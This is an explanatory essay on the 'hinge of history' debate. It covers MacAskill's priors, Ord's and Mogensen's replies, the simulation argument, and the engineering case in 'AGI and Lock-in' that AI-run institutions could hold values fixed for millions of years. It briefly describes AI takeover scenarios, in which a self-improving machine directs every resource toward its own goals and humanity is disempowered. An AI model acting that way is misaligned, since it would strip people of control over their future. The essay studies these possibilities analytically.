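# Why the present may be unusually influential for reasons other than extinction

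## The claim and the terms it uses

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that people alive now can affect the very long-term future more than people at most other times can. The best-known reason is the danger of human extinction, since preventing it makes every later generation possible. Several of these writers also give a reason that would apply even if extinction were impossible. They argue that advanced artificial intelligence could allow whoever controls it to keep values, institutions or a distribution of power in place for far longer than any have lasted before, perhaps for millions of years. If so, the decisions people make just before that becomes possible could matter for as long as civilisation lasts.

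The idea that the present has a special place in history owes much to the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". Parfit was thinking mainly of survival. He thought humanity was gaining the power to transform itself and its surroundings, and would be safer once its descendants had spread through the galaxy. He made the claim in passing and hardly argued for it. According to *Hinge of history*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, those who have since taken it up include the philosopher Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

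### How to measure the influence of a time

"Important" and "critical" are vague words, and the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, replaced them with a quantity. The influence of a time (his word is "influentialness") is how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, instead of investing it for later. Expected good is the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. MacAskill fits this into a model by Philip Trammell, who works on the timing of philanthropy. In Trammell's model the good that spending does depends on its amount, on how quickly returns diminish, and on a scale factor for the opportunities of the time:

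expected good at time *t* = *a*(*t*) × *u*(*x*(*t*))

Here *x* is the amount, *u* is a curve that flattens as the amount grows, and *a* is the scale factor. Influence is *a*.

Under this definition, unlike in everyday use, influence depends on what a person could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who foresaw Hitler's career and could have talked him out of politics would count as highly influential even if they kept quiet. Knowledge matters as much as opportunity. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had a chance to steer the whole human future but no way of knowing it. That hunter-gatherer lived at a pivotal time but had little influence, because no amount of resources would have helped. By the same reasoning, people in the future might have more influence than people today, even with worse opportunities, because they understand more.

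The calculation uses the probability estimates of whoever is deciding now. Suppose a donor thinks she has a 60% chance of using a unit of resources well, and that a successor would have an 80% chance. If good use is worth 1 and bad use 0, she should hand the resources on and accept a loss of up to 0.2 in value to do so. Influence also varies between people at the same time. A farmer in the rural Central African Republic may not have access to opportunities that a foundation in London or San Francisco has.

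The claim about the present comes in different strengths, and an argument against one version may not count against another. In its strict form, the hinge of history claim is that no other time, past or future, has as much influence as the present. A more modest version is that the present is among the most influential times. MacAskill mainly tests a claim of this kind, that people today are among the very most influential people (say, the top million) out of the astronomical number who will ever live. A still more modest version is that the present is unusually influential, meaning that it has more influence than most times. A century could have more influence than nine-tenths of all centuries and still have far less than the most influential one.

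MacAskill argued in 2020 that the top-million claim is very unlikely, based on prior probability and past trends, though he granted that there are strong arguments for calling this century unusually influential. He has since moved towards the stronger view. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that people who reason from the mechanics of a trend had forecast better than he expected, and that the evidence about AI had become far better since 2017.

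### Extinction and lock-in as reasons

MacAskill knows of two views that would support the strict hinge claim. One is the time of perils view, named after a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity is passing through a period of unusually high extinction risk, which began with nuclear weapons and will end when wisdom catches up with technology or when people have settled other planets. The high risk must be temporary, because if it lasted for ever, the expected future would be short and reducing today's risk would save little. People must also be able to reduce the risk, or living through this period would give them no influence over it.

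The value lock-in view is that some coming technology will let the people or other agents alive at the time maintain their values indefinitely, and so control the broad course of everything afterwards. MacAskill associates it above all with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, early writers on the dangers of AI, who expected a machine that could improve its own intelligence to overtake all of humanity, perhaps within days or weeks. The machine would then direct every resource within reach toward its own goals. The case that the present is unusually influential for reasons other than extinction rests on this view and on variants in which a constitution or a ruling group might last instead of a set of values. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own argument that this century may be the most important, and called his earlier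 treatment of it hand-wavy.

Most recent versions of the claim assume artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define this as AI good enough that someone could build a system to perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument does not require anything smarter. Many writers expect AGI to cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI progresses very rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. MacAskill and his colleagues use a century of technological development in a decade as their benchmark. He asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Manhattan Project would take three months from its start to Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last little more than a day, but people would think no faster than before. Ord,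 by contrast, expects AI to help improve AI through a gradual feedback loop among thousands of researchers and machines, probably without an explosion, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of his views.

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. Extinction is the obvious example, but *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) also includes the permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia from which no one can recover. Some kinds of lock-in may therefore qualify too.

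### What lock-in means

Ord, as quoted by Finnveden and colleagues, describes lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues reject this wording because it doesn't specify for whom change is impossible. Applying it requires deciding which agents count and what options they have, which is hard when someone has created the agents to dislike certain changes. For example, an AI system that commands the army might have been given the goal of upholding a constitution. It could rewrite the text tomorrow, but it never will. One can argue either way about whether change is impossible in that case.

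Their replacement definition is based on uncertainty. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand, and afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has more than a trivial probability. The probabilities are those of a very well-informed observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course but still could not predict the weather or the DNA of people not yet born. A person with less information can therefore say that some institution is "50% likely to be very stable".

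In an invented example, the great powers are negotiating a treaty to place all their military AI systems under one constitution, and the talks have a one-in-four chance of success. Four world orders might prevail in the long run. The last column gives each an invented value, on a scale where the best feasible future scores 100.

| Long-run world order | Before the talks | After, with a treaty | After, without one | Value |
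|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of democracies | 40% | 94% | 22% | 60 |
| One dominant state | 30% | 3% | 39% | 40 |
| Balance among several powers | 20% | 2% | 26% | 50 |
| Rule by a small group | 10% | 1% | 13% | 10 |

Before the talks, any of the four orders could realistically come about. If the powers sign, one order has a 94% chance of coming about and the other three share the remaining 6%. This counts as lock-in even though every signatory would still be physically able to break the treaty. If the talks fail, the future stays about as open as it was.

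The definition of lock-in is broad enough to include human extinction. It would also include independent groups of settlers leaving for space in different directions, if that made worldwide coordination permanently impossible. Finnveden and colleagues worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range and will very probably never adopt values outside it. They count it even if it eventually ends, provided it lasts at least millions of years and greatly affects how good the future is. They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash ruler who locks in his first guess from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

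Other definitions depend only on how long a feature lasts. *What is lock-in?*, a survey from the group Formation Research, treats a feature as locked in if it stays the same, within some margin of error, for a long time. It accepts that the Great Wall of China and the pyramids therefore count, and then sorts lock-ins into positive, negative and neutral ones. But this definition misses cases in which an early event matters a great deal even though no particular feature persists. MacAskill gives an example in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In his example, the United States and China compete to become the dominant power after someone builds superintelligence that does what its makers intend. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the following ages, but which country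 won could still alter how good the future is likely to be.

For this reason MacAskill prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence. An effect qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. It could easily have failed to occur, had history gone another way.
2. It lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, on the assumption that this lifetime is long.
3. It predictably changes the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

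He framed the conditions as an answer to the objection that the effects of our actions "wash out", or fade until they make no predictable difference. The treaty in the example meets the first condition because the talks might well fail. It meets the second because the percentages describe the long run. If the treaty had lapsed after fifty years and left no trace, the columns with and without it would be identical, and its effect would have washed out. The treaty also raises the expected value score from 43.1 to 58.7. Someone who thought all four orders equally good would see lock-in here but no persistent path-dependence.

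The example also shows how lock-in relates to influence. A campaign that raised the chance of a treaty by one percentage point would add about 0.16 to the expected score. Whether that made the time of the talks unusually influential would depend on how much the same money could add at other times. If it could usually add as much, the time of the talks would be ordinary, even though the lock-in was real.

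MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly through events other than extinction or the disempowerment of humanity by AI. This figure is his judgement and does not come from a model. In the invented example, the variance falls by about a fifth, from 221 before the talks to 175 afterwards, averaged over success and failure. He therefore expects this century's events to resolve somewhat more of the uncertainty than the treaty talks would, but to leave most of it unresolved.

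Several things could be locked in. Forethought treats values as the most important, including values that specify how they should be revised. Institutions could also be locked in, such as a constitution or a treaty that AI systems enforce. Power might stay with one person, one country or a coalition, or several powers might keep a permanent balance because each finds defence much easier than attack. Similarly, if the holder of a star system can always defend it, the first division of resources in space could shape every later one.

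### What the answer would change in practice

How influential the present is affects whether a donor who cares about the distant future should spend now or save. MacAskill calculates that a fund earning a real return of 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Much of that growth only keeps pace with the economy, but if returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point, the fund's share of world wealth still rises sevenfold. Leaving aside diminishing returns and the chance that the fund fails or its trustees change their aims, spending now makes sense only if a given share of the world's wealth can do at least seven times as much good today as it could in 200 years. Lock-in within a few decades could easily create such a gap, because the saved money would be spent after the largest questions had been settled.

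The answer also affects which problems deserve attention. Forethought's *Better Futures* splits the value of the future into Surviving, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. If, for illustration, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10% of the best feasible value, their product is 8%. Perfect safety from catastrophe would raise the product by 2 points, to 10%, while perfect Flourishing would raise it by 72 points, to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. These figures compare the sizes of the two problems but don't measure how much a given effort could achieve on either. If no effect on Flourishing lasted, there would be no useful work to do on the larger problem. MacAskill thinks there is such work, and his *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) urged the movement to look beyond traditional AI safety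 to such matters as the character of AI systems, their welfare and their powers of persuasion.

Governments and companies face a similar choice between acting and waiting. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) points out that some bargains, like insurance, depend on ignorance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning only while neither knows whether it will strike. Similarly, rivals who cannot yet tell which of them AGI will favour might agree now to share the proceeds, but once the winner is known, it would have much less reason to sign. This counts against the view, held by many people, that it is wise to postpone binding decisions until after an intelligence explosion, when everyone will know more.

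## Arguments from prior probability and past trends

If civilisation lasts for millions of years, it would be a remarkable coincidence for its decisive moment to be now. This is a reason to doubt that the present is especially influential, and it requires no knowledge of AI. MacAskill formalised the argument in a forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), and then in his 2020 paper on the hinge of history. He also argued from past trends, which he thinks give later people more influence than we have.

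### The low starting probability

MacAskill begins with the self-sampling assumption, a rule for setting probabilities before looking at any evidence. Under this rule, a person should reason as if she were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If *n* people ever live, the chance that she is among the *m* who have the most of some quality is *m*/*n*. For example, someone who knows only that she is in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the 100 funniest people there.

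Applied to influence, the argument has four steps:

1. If humanity survives the next few centuries, an enormous number of people will probably live after us.
2. Before looking at the evidence, each of us should reason as a random draw from all of them.
3. The probability that we are among the million most influential people is therefore minute.
4. The evidence that we are among them is far too weak to make up for this.

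The Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years. With only a billion people per century, 10¹⁶ people would live in that time. If people also settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with 10¹⁶ people around each, the total would be 10²⁴. A person picked at random would then have a one in 10¹⁸ chance of being among the million most influential. MacAskill also makes the argument assuming only 10¹⁴ future people, which raises the chance to one in 100 million.

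Raising one in 100 million to one in ten would take very strong evidence. By Bayes's rule, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the Bayes factor. This factor is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Here the odds have to go from 1 : 99,999,999 to 1 : 9, so

Bayes factor needed = 99,999,999 ÷ 9 ≈ 11 million

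MacAskill rounds this to 10 million. He compares it with a randomised trial that has a p-value of 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme one time in twenty. Under reasonable assumptions, such a trial has a Bayes factor of about 3, which would raise a prior probability of one in 100 million to only one in 33 million. By convention, a factor of 100 counts as decisive. MacAskill sees no reason to give informal arguments about the future much more weight than a good trial, let alone three million times as much.

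The comparison makes the gap look wider than it is, because Bayes factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials, each with a factor of 3, would close it. However, arguments about the future of AI tend to share assumptions, so fifteen of them may provide little more evidence than one. MacAskill also made his judgement in 2020, when he could say that most of these arguments rested neither on data nor on extrapolated trends. The better evidence that has appeared since then bears only on the fourth step.

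### Why a surprising conclusion may point to a mistake

Some extremely improbable things are easy to believe. If someone shuffles a pack of cards and deals it face up, the order on the table had a prior probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet anyone watching would believe what they saw. If the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, the right reaction is to suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when some other plausible hypothesis would explain why it seems true, as with the ordered pack. He thinks the hinge of history claim is fishy because poor reasoning could easily lead people to believe it.

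He gives several reasons to expect poor reasoning about how influential the present is. Current events are vivid, while future technologies are unknown and past upheavals are easy to take for granted. People who want the world to take extinction more seriously have a motive to overstate the danger. People have also been wrong before, as with past alarms about trains, bicycles and horse manure. In ancient China, the philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals at "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

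In his 2019 post, MacAskill supposes that people living at the hinge would certainly see evidence of it, and that people in one ordinary century out of a hundred would see equally impressive evidence. The Bayes factor is then 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. He considered this rate of false alarms conservative, given how momentous the Reformation, the birth of Islam or the world wars must have seemed. However persuasive the evidence feels, it can't justify a larger update unless people in ordinary centuries hardly ever see evidence like it.

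This kind of suspicion can go too far. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) traces a similar idea to the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed that the more people a claim places in your power, the less probable you should think it. Yudkowsky, who named this the leverage penalty, objected that it could stop someone from believing in their own influence whatever the evidence. If there is always a one-in-a-billion chance that a person's senses or reasoning have failed completely, no evidence can have a Bayes factor much above a billion. People who gave a prior of one in 10¹⁸ to living at the hinge of history could then never raise it to even one in a million, even if they really did live there.

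### Weaker claims and larger units

The prior depends heavily on the exact claim. In 2019 MacAskill estimated a prior for the claim that this century is the most influential, counting centuries instead of people. He gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which makes the expected number of centuries at least a million. He then considered only the first tenth of them, which gave a prior of one in 100,000.

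The table applies the self-sampling rule to a single imagined future of 10¹⁴ people, with a billion in each of 100,000 centuries. The last two columns give the Bayes factors needed to reach probabilities of 10% and 50%.

| Claim | Prior | Factor for 10% | Factor for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential people | 1 in 100 million | 11 million | 100 million |
| This is the most influential century | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
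| This is one of the ten most influential centuries | 1 in 10,000 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| This century is in the top 1% | 1 in 100 | 11 | 99 |
| This century is in the top 10% | 1 in 10 | none needed | 9 |

Switching the unit from people to centuries makes the prior a thousand times higher, even though the imagined future is the same. The two units also measure different things, since this could be the most influential century even if most people alive in it had no influence.

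If "unusually influential" means in the top tenth of centuries, the present century has a 10% prior probability of qualifying. Evidence as strong as two independent trials, each with p = 0.05, would raise that to even odds. The argument from prior probability therefore has very little force against this weaker claim.

MacAskill anticipated that defenders of the claim might weaken it from "most influential" to "enormously influential", and he gave two replies. First, being in the top ten is only ten times more likely than being first, which is still very improbable. Second, if some later time has even more influence, people should consider saving their resources for it. The second reply only applies to times that savings can reach, which might mean the next thousand years. Over that period, this century has a one-in-ten prior chance of being the most influential, and if 100 billion people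 live in it, each of us has a one-in-100,000 chance of being among the million most influential. MacAskill grants that this restricted claim is more plausible, but he thinks it is harder to support, because whatever makes the present look special will probably still be true in two or three centuries.

### What is visibly unusual about the present

Some facts about the present would raise the probability a good deal even if AI did not exist. MacAskill thinks the best of these is the speed of economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow, and fast growth will take up only a small part of a long history. He adds that a period of fast growth is a likely time for someone to invent a decisive technology. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls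 in such a period, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us. Spreading that 10% evenly over 100 centuries gives this century a 0.1% chance, a hundred times the prior in the table.

Humanity also lives on only one planet, with a tiny population and economy compared with those of a civilisation spread over many stars. A given sum of money is therefore a larger share of the economy, and almost anyone can send a message to almost anyone else within seconds. MacAskill thinks living on one planet should be given a lot of weight too, but this may remain the case for tens of thousands of years. Fast growth also makes long-term plans harder to carry out, because the world keeps changing. Considering these arguments in 2019, he put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, and said that the figure felt made up.

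Karnofsky gives the same facts more weight. In *Most Important Century* he points out that the last few hundred years have been more eventful than the several million before them. *The Most Important Century*, the introduction to the series, concludes that the burden of proof for the claim that AI will transform the world this century should not be too high, partly because the century is already so strange. The two writers disagree mainly about how precisely the facts single out the present. Rapid growth shows that we live in an unusual few thousand years, but it does not by itself single out this century.

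### Mogensen on the meaning of the claim

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks MacAskill tested the wrong claim. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) points out that MacAskill's version includes the assumption that a vast civilisation will follow us. If we knew that, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent, because we would know that extinction was not coming. Parfit thought almost the opposite, that the present was decisive because our survival was in doubt.

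One could repair the claim by assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is vast. But then the arithmetic changes. Let *N* be the number of people still to come, counting those alive now, in millions. The self-sampling rule requires the average of 1/*N* over all possible futures, and this can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of *N*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last and a 90% chance of 10²⁴ people:

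1 ÷ (average of *N*) ≈ 1 in 10¹⁸

average of (1 ÷ *N*) ≈ 0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000

The correct figure is more than ten trillion times higher. MacAskill's 2019 prior contained the same error, and he later corrected the post to say the prior is 1/*n* if civilisation lasts *n* centuries. *Prior probability of this being the most important century*, a later forum piece, also averages as Mogensen does, but it measures this century by its share of all the computation that ever affects welfare, in brains or in machines.

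However, Mogensen's repair does little to help people who believe in lock-in. Nearly all of the increase comes from the future in which humanity dies out soon, where a person is more likely to be in the top million because far fewer people ever live. In the long future the chance is still one in 10¹⁸, and lock-in can matter for millions of years only if the future is long. MacAskill's corrected post makes the related point that both the time of perils view and the value lock-in view imply that, if people act wisely now, a vast future will follow and this century will have been the most influential. He can therefore reasonably test that combination.

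An earlier paper, Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), uses the same rule to reach a grimmer conclusion, that being one of the most important people is evidence that humanity will soon die out. Suppose that either 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live, and that in both cases the most important are the 10 billion who live through the time of perils. A random person has a 10% chance of being one of them if the total is 100 billion, and a 0.01% chance if it is 100 trillion. Someone who starts out 95% confident in the larger total, and then learns that she is one of the 10 billion, should become 98% confident in the smaller one.

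This resembles the older Doomsday Argument, which draws the same conclusion from how early in history we were born. Mogensen rejects that argument because someone who already knows where and when she lives learns nothing more from her birth rank, but he thinks his own version survives this objection. Someone could still avoid the gloomy conclusion by becoming much less confident that people today can affect the long-run future at all, though a believer in lock-in would then have to give up that belief.

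### Priors that favour early times

Replying to the 2019 post, Ord agreed that no available evidence could overcome MacAskill's prior, but he rejected the prior. A lock-in or an existential catastrophe rules out later ones, so it is more likely to happen in an early century than in a late one. If the risk were 1% per century until the event happened, its chance of happening would be 1% in the first century and 0.37% in the hundredth.

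One can use Laplace's rule of succession when the risk is unknown. If every possible rate is assumed to be equally likely beforehand, and an event has not happened in *n* periods, the chance of it happening in the next period is 1/(*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is one in 2,002. Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near zero and one and lowers the chance to one in 4,002.

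He then argued for measuring time by human lives. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so this century is a much larger share of human history in lives than in years. Counted this way, the chance of a pivotal event is about 5%, or 2.5% with the Jeffreys prior, which is thousands of times higher than MacAskill's figure. Ordinary evidence could easily raise it above 10%.

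MacAskill answered that Ord had changed the question. Ord's 5% is the probability that a pivotal event happens, whereas MacAskill wants to know whether people now have more influence than anyone else. A lock-in that nobody could steer would be a pivotal event, but it wouldn't give people that influence. He also thought the method gave absurd results elsewhere, because the first human would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if she knew billions would follow. Ord replied that he would use the method only where the population size is radically unknown or where an early event rules out later ones.

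The result also depends on when the count begins. If it starts with the first farmers, about 100 centuries ago, the chance for this century is one in 102 instead of one in 2,002. Ord conceded that Laplace's rule also predicts poorly if no lock-in has happened yet, because at the outset it gives only a one-in-2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries will pass without one. MacAskill suggested that so many uneventful centuries should push us towards models in which lock-in is very rare.

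Neither man persuaded the other, but they came closer to agreeing than you would expect from their numbers. MacAskill accepted that earlier generations deserve more weight, and saw little difference between building this into the prior and treating it as evidence. Another participant averaged over several simple patterns that influence might follow over time, and estimated a more than 50% chance that the most influential time was in the past and about a 2% chance that it would come in the next ten centuries.

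Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, gave more concrete reasons for favouring early times. As the population grows, each person's share of influence shrinks. It also becomes more likely over time that lock-in has already happened. If the world had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of settling into a permanent state, the chance that it had not done so after 10,000 years would be about one in 22,000. Shulman added that lock-in requires technology that can make something permanent. If he is right, the most influential time comes soon after that technology becomes possible, and the remaining task is to find out when that will be.

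### The growth of influence over time

MacAskill's argument from trends, which does not depend on anyone's prior, starts from the claim that comparable people have had more and more influence over time, mainly because knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so the people we could leave our resources to will probably have more influence than we do.

MacAskill's main example is a well-educated European altruist in 1600, who probably believed that witches could summon storms, that werewolves lived in Belgium and that piles of straw produced mice. This person didn't know about the danger from asteroids and could have done nothing about it. They would also have thought slavery natural and the torture of heretics just, so their efforts to improve the future might well have made it worse. MacAskill would much prefer that they had saved the money for us. He thinks the same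 is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1920 or 1970, when nobody had yet described nuclear winter. Even people who only want to help their contemporaries have better options now, since no amount of money in the 1920s could buy the cheap lifesaving medicines that exist today.

He considers moral progress the most important part of this, but how much it matters depends on one's view of ethics. If later generations will come closer to moral truth, it makes sense to leave the money for them to spend. But a Victorian who wanted Victorian values to prevail would have had strong reason to spend it immediately.

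Shulman doubted that influence has risen so steadily. Computing pioneers such as Alan Turing discussed the dangers of intelligent machines, so an altruist around 1960 could have known about them. MacAskill conceded that he had probably been wrong to deny this. Almost no one else would have been working in the field at the time, and founding a field achieves far more per person than enlarging it by 1% later. Shulman thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than the present to work directly on existential risk. If so, influence may already be falling, and acting early is better than waiting.

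A lock-in would end the trend of rising influence, however steady it had been. In a passage of *The Abolition of Man* that MacAskill quotes, C. S. Lewis imagined "one dominant age", perhaps the hundredth century AD, that gained the power to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Everyone born later would be weaker, even if they had better machines, because that age would have decided how they would use those machines. Someone living just before that age would have seen influence rise for centuries, as we have, and could not have predicted the lock-in from the trend.

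In MacAskill's earlier example, a donor has a 60% chance of using her money well, while her successor has an 80% chance. A large enough risk of lock-in would outweigh the successor's greater knowledge. If lock-in would leave the successor nothing to influence, and the money does not grow, the donor should spend now if she thinks there is more than a 25% chance of lock-in before the successor can act, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the fund's share of world wealth grew sevenfold in the meantime, and returns did not diminish, the threshold would rise to about 89%. MacAskill's 2020 paper accounts for the risk of lock-in through a separate discount rate, so his trend argument alone does not include it.

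Mogensen finds the trend argument hard to assess because the definition of influence is ambiguous. MacAskill says that the relevant probabilities are our own, yet he rates the altruist of 1600 as less influential because of what that altruist did not know. MacAskill also defines influence by how much good a person *could* do, which false moral beliefs do not reduce. Mogensen suggests resolving the ambiguity by imagining that the altruist tries to do the most good, choosing by the beliefs of 1600, and then judging that choice by our beliefs.

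He sees a deeper problem in the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment, but he seems to count shaping an era's values through religion as direct spending. This matters for lock-in because a campaign to spread better values before values become permanent could count as either. If investment meant any effort aimed at distant results, all work on the long-run future would be investment, and there would be no choice between the two.

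Even with a clear definition, a rising trend might not favour investing. Suppose a given sum could do 1 unit of good in 1600, 5 in 1900 and 20 today, and that at each date spending and investing were equally good. Influence would have risen twentyfold, but a donor today would have no reason to invest rather than spend. That choice depends on how much good each option would do, and MacAskill compares only how much good people could do by spending at different times.

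### The simulation argument

Another explanation for seeming to live at the hinge of history is that we live in a computer simulation of it. Harris explains in *Summary*, an outline of a paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, that future people might run millions of simulations of the 21st century. The people inside would seem to themselves to be really living in that century. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated people, we are probably simulated.

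In the 2019 post, MacAskill connected this to how influential our time is. Historians study the Industrial Revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, so our descendants would probably simulate pivotal times more than dull ones. Evidence that our time is pivotal would then also be evidence that we are simulated. A simulation might stop at any moment, so its inhabitants would have little long-run future to influence. MacAskill mentioned the argument without relying on it, and thought it more likely that some of the arguments for our time being pivotal were weak.

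Shulman replied with an example in which people at the real hinge influence 10⁶⁰ future people and simulators copy their lives 10⁵⁰ times, while people at an ordinary time influence 10⁵⁵ and are copied 10⁴² times. If all the copies of a person make the same choice, almost all of the choice's effect comes from the one who is not simulated, so people at the hinge still matter most. But if each copy counts only its own expected effect, someone at the apparent hinge has a one-in-10⁵⁰ chance of influencing 10⁶⁰ people, an average of 10¹⁰. The average for someone at the ordinary time is 10¹³, so people at the hinge no longer matter most, although both figures are still enormous.

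The Center on Long-Term Risk considers what simulated people should do. Most simulations are probably short, since the same computing power can run many short ones or a single long one. Helping others in the near term would then help them in every copy at once. Work on the far future still comes out several orders of magnitude more important in the Center's rough calculation.

### Where prior reasoning runs out

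Ord also objected that MacAskill's prior has implausibly strong implications. If AI causes a lock-in this century and people can steer it, then this is very probably the most influential century. Anyone who gives the hinge claim a probability of one in 1,000 must therefore give a steerable lock-in this century a probability of about one in 1,000 or lower. The rules of probability don't determine which estimate to revise if the two conflict. Someone who trusts the prior will conclude that such a lock-in is extremely unlikely, while someone who has studied how AI might preserve a set of values may decide that the prior was wrong.

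Given their prior probabilities, the claim that this is the most influential time ever needs far stronger evidence than the claim that it is an unusually influential one. Prior reasoning also gives us good reason to distrust a mere sense of living in momentous times. But it cannot establish whether a machine could keep a constitution or a set of values unchanged for a million years, because that depends on facts about computers, error correction and the control of territory.

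## Engineering arguments that AI could hold values and institutions fixed

The most thorough argument that machines could keep values or institutions unchanged for millions of years is *AGI and Lock-in*. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make three claims in it, all of which assume that AGI exists:

1. People could preserve a highly detailed statement of values far into the future without losing any information.
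2. With enough investment, they could build AI-run institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves required them to stop.
3. If most of the leading powers, economic and military, jointly founded such an institution and armed it well enough to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

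They argue only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They use "feasible" to mean that well-funded people who wanted stability could reasonably develop the technology, though it might take some time after the first AGI.

### Preserving a statement of values

Writing preserves only a small part of what people think. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have said about a dilemma raised by a new technology, because they left too few details of their views. An AGI could preserve much more. Its makers could spend years discussing with it how their principles apply to unusual cases, and their successors could then consult it. Whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that thinks as the original did, would let people store their own minds.

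The method would work for many kinds of values, though not for those that condemn lock-in. A group could preserve a rule that all major decisions must be democratic, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a religion, or an instruction to do whatever some set of people would have wanted.

A stored mind is a very long string of digits, and hardware occasionally changes a digit by accident, for instance when a cosmic ray hits a chip. The simplest form of digital error correction is to keep several copies of each digit and trust the majority. Suppose each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two copies are:

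3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

A majority of five fails about 0.001% of the time, and a majority of seven about 0.00003%. Each extra pair of copies makes failure about thirty times rarer. Engineers also have more efficient codes. According to the noisy-channel theorem, a basic result in information theory, a long enough message can be encoded at a fixed multiple of its original length with as small a chance of error as anyone likes.

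Computation is harder to protect than storage, because an error in one step can spoil every later step. One remedy is to split the work into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware, and pass on the most common answer. The amount of hardware then has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations, *w*, so the total work is proportional to *w* log *w*. Going from a million operations to a trillion makes the calculation a million times longer but only doubles the redundancy each operation needs.

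In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. The reply used an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day, and assumed that the system resets every bit once a day to the value held by most copies. With a single copy, each bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. With three copies, the petabyte would still accumulate a million or more errors. With five, it would have a 99.99% chance of containing no errors.

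Keeping copies at separate sites protects data against earthquakes and careless operators. If each of five sites has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and someone replaces a lost copy within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site has the data at every moment for a billion years. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. Another comment raised the worry that a civilisation devoting 96% of its storage to backups might lose out to less cautious rivals. Finnveden answered that the backups would take up little storage if they covered only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the civilisation's main decision-makers.

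These figures depend on someone supplying electricity and replacing worn-out drives, and on errors being independent. If some common cause corrupts every copy 0.1% of the time, a majority of five will fail about 0.1% of the time instead of 0.001%, and fifty copies will do no better. Keeping copies at distant sites protects against some common causes, such as fires and floods, but not against a mistake that was already in the original.

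### Carrying it out faithfully

Error correction preserves data, but it can't make a system act on the data as its makers intended. The makers would first have to build an AI with the right goals, which researchers call the alignment problem, and then stop those goals from changing as the AI learned.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved the alignment problem, but they think lock-in requires only an easier version of it. AI of roughly human ability would be enough. A dominant institution could ban rival systems, so its own would not have to be the fastest or cheapest and could undergo very slow, expensive checks. The AI's goals could also differ somewhat from its makers'. An AI that enforces a weapons ban, for example, could disagree with them about borderline cases as long as it stopped every flagrant violation.

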